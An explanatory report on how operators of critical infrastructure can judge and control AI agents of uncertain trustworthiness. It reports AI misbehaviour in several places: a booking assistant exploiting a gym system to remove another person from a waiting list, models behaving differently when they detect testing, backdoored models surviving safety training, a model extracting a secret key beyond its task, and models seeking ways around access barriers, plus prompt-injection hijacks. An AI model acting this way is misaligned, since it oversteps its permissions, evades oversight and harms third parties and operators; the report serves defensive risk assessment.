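# Managing AI agents of uncertain trustworthiness in critical infrastructure

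## Why an agent's trustworthiness is uncertain, and the two ways to misjudge it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, through software tools or machines, to reach a goal someone has given it. Operators of essential services, such as power and water companies, have started to give agents work. They decide what an agent may do, but they cannot verify in advance what it will do in every situation it meets. An operator can therefore make two errors: trusting an agent that does harm, or stopping one that does none. A precaution against either error tends to make the other more frequent, and both can injure someone when people depend on the service hour by hour.

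### Agents and the services they enter

An AI agent acts on its own output, whereas ordinary generative AI produces text or images for a person to use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists an agent's usual parts: a large language model (an AI model trained on text, which here also picks the next step), external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. A person designs the system and sets a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime. The agent then chooses the steps and carries them out without continuous supervision, sometimes creating sub-agents to do parts of the job. The goal "minimise downtime" leaves out nearly everything an engineer would take for granted, such as the need to keep installing security updates, and the agent has to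 fill those gaps itself.

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as electricity, drinking water, hospitals, payments and transport. Much of it runs on operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do.

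Switching something off in critical infrastructure can itself cause an accident, whereas an office IT department can suspend a suspicious account for an afternoon and do little more than irritate someone. According to the summary of the NIST guide in LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, availability usually ranks above confidentiality in operational technology, and safety may override a security decision. Engineers often cannot patch or upgrade the older equipment, and controllers that must respond in real time leave little room for security checks. Safety here means physical safety. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with eight other agencies, gives dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic as examples of what operational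 technology controls.

It is only partly clear how widely these services use agents. Utilities are the best-documented case. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reported that more utilities were using AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) added demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US energy department is funding tools that would help manage the grid and support its human controllers in real time. New York's Public Service Commission moved in September to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton,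 2026) reported the regulators' view that the growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

Much of this is prediction, such as demand forecasting, which doesn't require an agent. In May 2026, the six agencies behind the Australian guidance wrote that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure", but gave no figures. CISA and its partners describe more specifically where AI is used. They use the Purdue Model, a common way of layering an industrial network, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery. Language models typically work in the business levels, where the agencies also place their examples of agents. An agent at those levels doesn't directly control a valve, but it can still affect equipment through a maintenance schedule,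 which determines which pumps are inspected first.

One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. No survey backs this judgement, but if it is roughly right, many operators could not tell even afterwards whether they had been right to trust a system.

### Why testing leaves the question open

Engineers can check what conventional software will do by following its written rules. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why this does not work for AI agents. Developers train a neural network on data instead of writing its rules, and its behaviour comes from the interaction of up to trillions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read like code. Most evidence about an agent therefore comes from how it has behaved so far.

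An agent's past behaviour can mislead even when the agent isn't hiding anything. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to run an obstacle course and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. The agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and no test on the original courses could have shown the difference.

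A second difficulty is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. On some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for the model before it. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. Anthropic's researchers have also deliberately trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. These models passed the standard safety evaluations, and their hidden behaviour persisted after further safety training.

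None of this shows that a given agent is harmful. CNAS acknowledges that the worst behaviour so far has come from experiments, some of them contrived, and that deployed systems have behaved less badly. In a full loss of control, the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) still calls this hypothetical, but finds that each of its seven warning signs, including deception and resistance to shutdown, has appeared in experiments, academic research or production use. An operator therefore has good reason to doubt an agent, but much weaker reason to presume it is harmful.

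### Four sources of harm

An agent is aligned if it pursues what its operator intends and misaligned if it pursues something else. The standard example in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a reboot. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means that the agent achieves its goal as literally stated but in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

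An honest mistake looks similar to misalignment from outside. The agent has the right goal but fails because an instruction was ambiguous, a sensor reading was false, or another agent upstream made up a fact. CNAS argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but that extra capability can make a misaligned model worse because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. A misaligned agent is also less likely than a mistaken one to correct its course, and more likely to resist correction.

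Outsiders can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a phishing email might lead an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. The agencies also describe a slower route, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's broad permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like the normal work of a trusted agent.

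Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens, so an impostor who steals one can issue commands in the agent's name without any access to the agent itself. Theft is easier where an organisation never changes its keys or shares one among several agents. After a theft, the operator could examine the real agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong with it.

### The gym waiting list

A small Australian case shows how hard it can be to assign a real event to one of these sources. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) recounts a report by the broadcaster ABC on 10 August 2026. A man named Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw, an assistant running Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another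 class, and he asked whether the assistant could move him up. It tested the system, found that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. The assistant told him plainly what it had done. When he told it to undo the change, it said it could not put the other person back.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day and classed the case as goal misalignment, specifically specification gaming. That reading is fair, but a loosely worded question and a badly secured website also contributed, and the open report to Andrew is about as consistent with a misunderstanding as with a wrong goal. For an operator, the label matters less than the fact that the agent produced the result Andrew wanted by means he had not approved, and that by the time he heard about it, nobody could reverse it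 through the assistant.

### What officials count as a control incident

In October 2026, three US agencies defined events of this kind as "SI control incidents". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, calls the systems it covers "super intelligence", or SI. An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the stated or implied policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to set the bounds of the task or keep humans in oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. According to a footnote, actions that follow from an attacker's prompt injection, or from a backdoor that someone built into the model on purpose, count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary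 cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that came close to being an incident and posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

The gym case fits fairly well, because nobody told the assistant to cancel a stranger's place. But the booking rules belonged to the gym, not to Andrew, so the case qualifies only if his request implied that the assistant shouldn't push other people out. One place on a waiting list also may not be "significant".

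NIST and its partners separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents because an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The damage from a control incident may also lie outside computing, as when an agent moves physical machinery or money without authority. The document mainly addresses organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, which need to know when their own agents misbehave. But when an alarm shows that the chlorine dose has been cut, a water company does not know which of the four cases it faces, and the water is equally unsafe in all of them. CNAS adds that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools can detect both. An operator that prepared only for control incidents would be unprepared for both kinds of attack and for any mistake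 an agent makes within its permissions.

The source becomes important again once the immediate danger is over, because the repairs differ.

| Source of harm | Origin of the harmful action | Control incident? | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | The agent's own goal | Yes, if it breaks the operator's limits | Replace the model or narrow its task |
| Honest mistake | A misread instruction or bad data | Only if the error breaks a limit | Clearer instructions, better data |
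| Hijacked agent | An outsider's planted instruction | No | Close the channel the instruction came through |
| Impostor | An outsider with stolen credentials | No | Revoke the keys and issue new ones |

### False friends and false foes

Whatever the source, the operator has to treat each agent, and each action, as either harmless or harmful, and the truth may be otherwise.

| | Operator trusts it | Operator stops it |
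|---|---|---|
| **Harmless in fact** | The work gets done | False foe |
| **Harmful in fact** | False friend | The operator prevents the harm |

The terms "false friend" and "false foe" echo the military problem of telling friend from enemy. The two allied aircraft that Patriot missile systems shot down in 2003 were false foes. In a utility, a false friend could be a water company's scheduling agent that an outsider has hijacked. The agent postpones the inspection of a worn dosing pump, the company lets the change through because it looks routine, and the pump fails. A false foe could be a power company's agent that correctly pulls a repair crew off planned work and sends it to an overheating transformer. The company suspends the agent because the sudden change looks suspicious, the crew stays where it was, the transformer burns out, and customers lose power. CISA and its partners warn of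 the same kind of loss when they list alarm errors by AI systems as a cause of unnecessary downtime and even safety incidents.

An agent and its actions can also fall in different rows of the table, since a misaligned agent may do useful, harmless work for months and an aligned agent can issue a disastrous command.

An operator might hope to abolish the worse error and live with the other. To see what that costs, let *p* be the operator's estimate of the probability that a given action is harmful, and let *t* be the threshold, the value of *p* at which the operator intervenes. Two rates follow:

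- false-friend rate = the share of harmful actions with *p* below *t*
- false-foe rate = the share of harmless actions with *p* at or above *t*

Raising *t* lets more actions through, so false friends rise and false foes fall. Lowering it does the reverse. If some harmful actions look as innocent as any action can, which is what a competent hijacker aims for, the operator can catch them all only by lowering *t* to the lowest estimate that any action receives. This stops every action, so the false-foe rate is 100 per cent. Similarly, if some harmless actions look as alarming as the worst attack, the operator can avoid all false foes only by never intervening, which makes the false-friend rate 100 per cent.

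The operator has to trade one error against the other because the evidence for harmful and harmless actions overlaps. Better evidence reduces both errors, and evidence that separated the actions perfectly would let a single threshold eliminate them, but no one has evidence that good about present-day agents. The operator can also ease this tradeoff by holding actions for a person to approve or by limiting what the agent can damage, which is why the allied agencies would confine agents to low-risk tasks. However, holding an action delays it, and an agent that can damage very little can usually do little useful work.

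The operator first ranks what the agent could damage and estimates how likely harm is. It then decides how many decisions the agent may influence, places the agent in the network accordingly, and makes sure that commands in the agent's name come from that agent. Finally, it chooses the threshold at which it will intervene, assigns a person or system to keep watch, and prepares to answer an alarm without shutting down the service.

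## Ranking what the agent could reach by the harm it could do

An operator first lists its critical resources, which are the systems, credentials, data stores and processes whose misuse or loss would seriously harm the service or the public. It ranks them by how bad the harm would be, and only then asks how likely an agent is to cause it. Engineers at a water company can work out fairly well what happens when chlorine dosing stops, but nobody can estimate as confidently how often an agent would stop it. If the company started with that estimate and guessed low, it could drop the dosing system from the list before anyone had examined it.

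### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy, has turned this ordering into a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes it as a way to help power, water and gas utilities guard against sabotage through computers. The laboratory starts from the premise that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network it targets. In *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), the team applying the method sets aside the attacker's intent and assumes that the attacker already holds every credential, understands the equipment, and has whatever tools and expertise the job requires. This is a severe assumption about an outsider, but it comes close to describing an AI agent, which works with credentials that the operator gave it.

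The method has four phases. The team ranks the events that would do the most damage, then maps the systems each event depends on, including any unverified trust between them. Next, it works out what an attacker would have to know and do to cause each event. Finally, it looks for an engineering change that makes the physical effect impossible. If there isn't one, the team uses the attacker's requirements to decide what to watch for.

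The ranking phase starts by setting bounds, because an imaginary attacker with unlimited access can wreck almost anything. Managers decide what size of loss the organisation could not tolerate and which systems the team will examine. In one example from Freeman and colleagues, the team considers only outages tied to the transmission system that would cost more than $1 million to repair. The team then lists possible events, drawing on attacks as well as past human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters, and removes those that nobody could cause through a computer. Including accidents is particularly useful when assessing AI agents, since an agent can repeat an old human error without any hostile purpose.

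The team scores each remaining event from 0 to 5 on six criteria and multiplies each score by a weight. Freeman and colleagues work through a real failure at a power plant that lost power during commissioning, which took down its control system. Neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, so the steam turbine slowed to a stop without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million, and the plant lost another $30 million in income.

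| Criterion | Weight | Score for the turbine failure | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Number of systems affected | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **38 of a possible 70 (54%)** |

Adding up points in this way can give a lethal event a low score. Suppose an event could kill several people at one site but would otherwise cause little disruption. It scores 5 on safety, which has a weight of 2, and 0 on everything else, for a total of 10 points out of 70, or 14 per cent. Raising the safety weight to 3, the top of the usual range, increases this only to 20 per cent. Freeman and colleagues tell each organisation to choose its own criteria and weights. A water company would do well to add a rule that any event that could kill someone stays on the list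 whatever its total.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. Members of a team will score the same event differently, and Freeman and colleagues let the team change the weights if the totals are too close together. They also ask the team to write down its reasons, which will probably be more useful to a later reader than the score.

In the laboratory's guide to the second phase, Buddenbohm and Freeman (2020) also warn that the collected information would show an attacker exactly where to strike, so the organisation must restrict who can read it. The restriction should cover agents too, because if a company leaves its ranking in a folder that an agent reads and summarises, the agent has a list of the company's weakest points.

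### Four questions for scoring an agent's reach

None of the six criteria covers how quickly anyone would notice the harm. That matters a good deal with an agent, which can issue a hundred commands while an engineer reads the first. An operator can cover this and most of what the laboratory's criteria measure with four questions:

- How large is the loss, counting injuries and interrupted service as well as money?
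- Can the operator undo it?
- Does the harm arrive before anyone is likely to detect the action?
- What else fails with it?

A large loss that the operator can reverse in an hour may deserve less protection than a moderate one that is permanent. In the gym case, the assistant took one person's place on a waiting list, a tiny loss that it could not undo. To judge whether harm would occur before detection, the operator compares how long the action takes to cause damage with how long someone takes to notice. Even slow damage can occur before detection if nobody is looking. The operator asks the last question to find shared dependencies, such as two pumping stations that take their settings from the same server.

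### What the law already ranks

Grid operators in North America must rate their computer systems as low, medium or high impact, according to the harm that the systems' loss, compromise or misuse could do to the grid. Including misuse is important for agents, because an agent with valid access can misuse a system without breaking into anything. The rating determines which other security standards apply. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. FERC approved a new version of the rating standard in March 2026 (*North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8*, 2026).

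The criteria rely heavily on the size and role of the equipment. Under an earlier version of the standard, as Power Magazine explains, the control centres of reliability coordinators and large balancing authorities, which keep whole regions of the grid stable, rate high. For most control centres that run power stations, the medium rating begins at 1,500 megawatts. The new version gives a transmission control centre points for each line it controls, with more points for higher voltages, and generally sets the threshold between low and medium at 6,000 points. Fixed thresholds like these are easy to audit, but a rating based on one control centre's equipment can miss a danger spread over many small sites.

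FERC (2026) addressed that gap in a separate rule published the same day, which deals with the risk of a coordinated attack through many low-impact systems at once. The rule adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. A single agent with one login for a hundred small substations creates the same exposure on its own.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems by function. It treats a system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The duties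 for these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date in the 2024 version may therefore be out of date, and operators can find the one that applies in the Act's current consolidated text.

An agent that sets a chlorine dose would very likely fall in the legal high-risk class. One that installs updates on office servers probably would not, even if those servers carry the alarms from the chlorine plant. The legal class therefore sets only a minimum for an agent's risk ranking, and the operator still has to trace what each agent can reach.

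### Why supporting systems often rank above machinery

A list of critical resources that starts with pumps, valves and breakers tends to leave out the systems that control access to them. Someone with an administrator's credentials can do more harm than a single pump failure, because they can send commands to every pump on the network and the controllers will treat those commands as legitimate.

Update systems have similar reach, because their purpose is to change the software on many machines at once. Freeman and colleagues describe an electric utility that has standardised on one model of remote controller to simplify its field crews' work. An attacker who misused the maintenance software could put the same harmful code on every controller, and the utility might not have enough people to repair or replace them. Freeman and colleagues also include maintenance ticketing and the electronic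 tagging of equipment in their list of automated functions to examine, although both look like paperwork.

If an agent can delete or alter backups, harm elsewhere in the company that could have been reversed becomes permanent. The operator also has to trust what it restores. In the laboratory's scoring, an owner who can restore a system but isn't confident that it is clean gets the worst mark for integrity. Freeman and colleagues note that some systems are so central that an organisation could not safely run them again after an attack.

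Logs don't control physical equipment, but they are often the only evidence of what an agent did. An agent that can edit its own logs can hide any harm it does.

An operator can handle all of these by ranking each supporting system at least as high as the worst harm anyone could do through it. Many supporting systems will still rank low because they protect nothing important. Examples include a backup of last year's newsletters and credentials that open only a meeting-room calendar.

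### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 showed how much can depend on routine technical work. On 12 November, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services went down for about a day. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. Trouble at the bank JPMorgan Chase then caused delays at several other large banks. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Tangermann (2026) also reported failures affecting Apple's App Store, United Airlines and the National Security Agency's internal network for classified information.

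The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were separate and linked to "maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated attack (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that new technology had overwhelmed very old computer systems. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers that rushed efforts to patch security flaws found by AI had contributed to some of the outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some patches for such flaws were causing system failures.

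That explanation fits some of the outages better than others. The FAA's outage began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas, which flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. The work upgraded an old network, but nobody has described it as a security patch. Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a hidden defect in Windows, which emerged when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considered that combination normal, and it would have caused no disruption without the defect. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that a containment system also failed. Chase said only that it had a software bug, and Apple mentioned an internal update.

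Outside experts disagree about how much the official account explains. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that people have become dramatically better at finding flaws but the speed of fixing them has not kept pace, which would make hurried patching a plausible cause. His colleague Vasant Dhar said that nobody had fully explained anything. On the published evidence, hurried patches probably caused some of the failures, but they do not account for the two explained in most detail.

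For an operator ranking its resources, the more important fact is that the known triggers were ordinary jobs such as maintenance, an update and a cable replacement. A company could easily give an agent work like this because it seems routine.

An accident at a German hotel shows how an ordinary workflow can become critical without anyone deciding it should. On 13 November a fault in an automatic dosing system put too much chlorine into the pool at Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl, injuring 15 guests, four of whom went to hospital. *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the park operator's statement that an emailed safety warning had not arrived because of a Microsoft outage. Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, points out that no Microsoft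 service controlled the dosing. The account of the missing email comes from the company whose pool hurt people, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, office email had become part of the pool's safety equipment, and an inventory of pumps and chlorine tanks would not have listed it.

The same outage hit Defender and Intune, which companies use to detect attacks and manage their devices. A customer dealing with a problem in its own systems that day could have lost email and some of its response tools at the same time.

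### A water company with five tasks

The example from here on is an invented water company that is considering one AI agent for five tasks: summarising logs, scheduling maintenance, updating servers, adjusting pump settings and setting the chlorine dose. For each task, the company has estimated the average cost of one undetected harmful action, meaning one that nobody catches in time to prevent the damage. The estimates include injuries as well as repairs. The other four columns rate how badly each task does on the four questions. For the size of the loss, low means less than $100,000 and high means more than $1 million.

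| Task | Loss from one undetected harmful action | Size of loss | Difficulty of undoing it | Outruns detection | Takes other things down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log summaries | $500 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Maintenance scheduling | $20,000 | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Server updates | $400,000 | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Pump settings | $2 million | High | High | High | Medium |
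| Chlorine dosing | $20 million | High | High | Medium | High |

A bad log summary might leave out a warning, and staff could take days to notice. The harm stays small because the agent can read the logs but not change them, and because alarms go straight to the staff. In maintenance scheduling, the agent might postpone the inspection of a worn pump. The planner has weeks to spot this and restore the inspection to the schedule, and if the pump fails, a standby takes over.

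Server updates are harder to judge. A faulty update can go unnoticed for months. Wilkins reports that a Microsoft executive traced the November defect to an update in July. An update may also go to every server the company owns, including those that carry its alarms.

A sudden change in pump settings can send a surge of pressure through a main and burst it before an engineer can respond to the alert. Bad chlorine dosing can do far more damage, but usually more slowly. Sensors measure the chlorine continuously, and treated water normally spends time in tanks and pipes before anyone drinks it. Once people have drunk unsafe water, the company can't undo the harm, and an order not to use the supply would also disrupt hospitals, schools and restaurants.

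One harmful dosing command costs as much as ten harmful pump settings, 50 server updates, 1,000 maintenance changes or 40,000 log summaries. These differences will matter when the company decides how readily to intervene in each task. The four ratings show where a dollar figure is least reliable. A harmful server update costs a fifth as much as a harmful pump setting, but the harm can spread further, so the true cost depends heavily on what the servers are connected to.

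All five figures hold only if the agent can do nothing beyond the task. If the update tool could also install software on the dosing controllers, one bad update could cause the $20 million loss, and the company would have to rank server updates alongside chlorine dosing.

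## Estimating how likely the agent is to do harm

The water company knows roughly how much damage a harmful dosing command would do, but not how often its agent would send one. The probability that the agent is untrustworthy and the share of its actions that are harmful are both relevant, but they are different quantities. In this report, an agent is untrustworthy if it would do serious harm in some situation its job could present, even if it behaves well nearly all the time.

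Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful if the agent is untrustworthy, and one in 100,000 if it is trustworthy but makes honest mistakes. If the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is untrustworthy, it should expect about 1.1 harmful actions in 10,000 (0.10 × 1/1,000 + 0.90 × 1/100,000). This is an average over the two possibilities, and the agent's actual rate is either roughly ten times higher or roughly ten times lower. The company needs evidence to find out which kind of agent it has.

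Outsiders can raise the share of an agent's actions that are harmful without changing the agent, since even a trustworthy agent does harm when someone hijacks it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this by Gray Swan. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers hijacked GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of hijacked actions at a utility would also depend on how many people attack it.

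### What developers publish

For Astra's system card, a document describing the new model and its tests, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to AI agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra produce a new ending while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model graded the results from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one severity 3 case, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages. Severity 4 means behaviour that looks like part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor flagged no such cases.

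The card also reports several tests with quite different results.

| Situation | Behaviour counted | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking exercise with a planted shortcut | Attacked the off-limits shortcut | 0% | 55.4% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Severity 3 or above | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Simulated office work with ambiguous instructions | Unintended harmful outcome | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Hard hacking exercise with the internet apparently open | Attacked outside targets | 12% | Not reported |
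| Barriers such as "access denied" messages | Looked for a way around | 19% | 64% |

Astra did better than Sol wherever OpenAI compared them, which helps an operator choose between the two. But Astra's rates of bad behaviour range from zero to 19 per cent, partly because the testers chose some situations to provoke it. None of the situations involved a pump. An operator therefore can't treat any one of these figures as the agent's rate of harm.

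OpenAI cited a zero result like this one in its launch announcement, where it told customers they could delegate with greater confidence. In the card, it cautions that the same result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the test with the open internet connection, which is a similar temptation, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Operators write the agent's instructions, so they may be able to reduce the risk by stating such limits explicitly.

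Cards sometimes omit what an outsider would need to interpret a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card did not give the number of test items behind one of its measures of factual error. Without that number, readers cannot work out how much a good score proves.

Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they judge overall how likely their models are to cause the gravest harms. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic has since said it became less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The company has been fairly open about its lapses. In an earlier risk report on the Mythos Preview model, it acknowledged errors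 in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, notes that the company had also disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

A worsening rating is a good reason for an operator to review agents already in use, but a reassuring rating is less helpful because it concerns only catastrophes. Water main bursts costing $2 million each could happen many times without contradicting a "low" risk of catastrophe.

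### Outside reviews, incidents and the operator's own tests

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it disputed several supporting claims and thought that similar behaviour might have gone undetected. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was harsher, finding that the report it examined did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviews like these can expose a weak argument, but reviewers often have little time with the model. For example, Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage.

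Incident records can show that a kind of misbehavior happens. For example, OpenAI designed its planted-shortcut test after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models seriously misbehaved while working on hard hacking exercises. But incident records can't be used to estimate how often misbehavior happens, because nobody counts the uneventful runs. A lack of recorded incidents is even weaker evidence where few operators could reconstruct what an agent did.

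Only the operator can test the agent with its own tools, data and instructions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting from an explicit claim, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For the water company, the claim might be that this version of the agent, with these tools, will send fewer than one harmful pump setting in 10,000. The test cases have to resemble the real work, including night shifts, broken sensors and storms.

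### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes *n* test runs without doing harm. Let *r* be its true rate of harmful runs, and assume the runs are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean series, set this chance to 5 per cent:

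(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = −2.996. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, and so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if an agent completes *n* runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. An agent with a failure rate that high or higher would complete *n* runs without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never had a certain complication, for series of more than 30 patients. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs if one fails.

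The monitor raised no severity-4 flag in Astra's 54,218 replayed coding tasks, so the upper bound under the rule is about 1 in 18,000. This assumes that the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, and it covers only coding at OpenAI.

The number of runs should depend on how much a failure would cost. Suppose the water company wants to show that harmful actions will cost it less than $10 per action on average. It then needs enough runs, *n*, that 3/*n* times the loss from a failure is below $10.

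| Task | Loss from one undetected harmful action | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log summaries | $500 | 150 |
| Maintenance scheduling | $20,000 | 6,000 |
| Server updates | $400,000 | 120,000 |
| Pump settings | $2 million | 600,000 |
| Chlorine dosing | $20 million | 6 million |

An afternoon of testing might settle the question for log summaries, but at one dosing command every five minutes, six million commands would take 57 years. A simulator could run them faster, but the result would depend on how well the simulator matched the plant. The company also shouldn't add up the five upper bounds to get a worst case for the agent as a whole, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, each bound is pessimistic and combining them compounds the pessimism.

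Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered software that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and an observer with no other reason to trust or distrust it. They showed that the chance of it running for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Aviation rules at the time called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already watched the software run that long without failing, about 114,000 years.

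Prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed, but only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who wants to be confident of a million hours of reliable operation, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours before testing. They thought better statistics could not solve this, because there is too little evidence. One response they describe is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

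The same calculation applies to a clean working record as to a clean test, and the record has the advantage that the work is real. But only actions whose harm someone would have noticed count. If nobody checks the agent's log summaries, 10,000 of them without a complaint are weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### What one passed test is worth

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of harm. To estimate the probability that the agent is untrustworthy, the company can start with a prior probability and use Bayes' theorem to update it, based on how often trustworthy and untrustworthy agents would each produce the observed test result.

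The behaviour of a developer's earlier models is one possible source for the company's prior. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* cites experience with prior models as one reason to expect good behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of reasoning: after *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other knowledge, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight well-behaved models in a row, the chance that the ninth behaves well would be 90 per cent, provided it resembles the others. The company could therefore start with a 10 per cent probability that its agent is untrustworthy.

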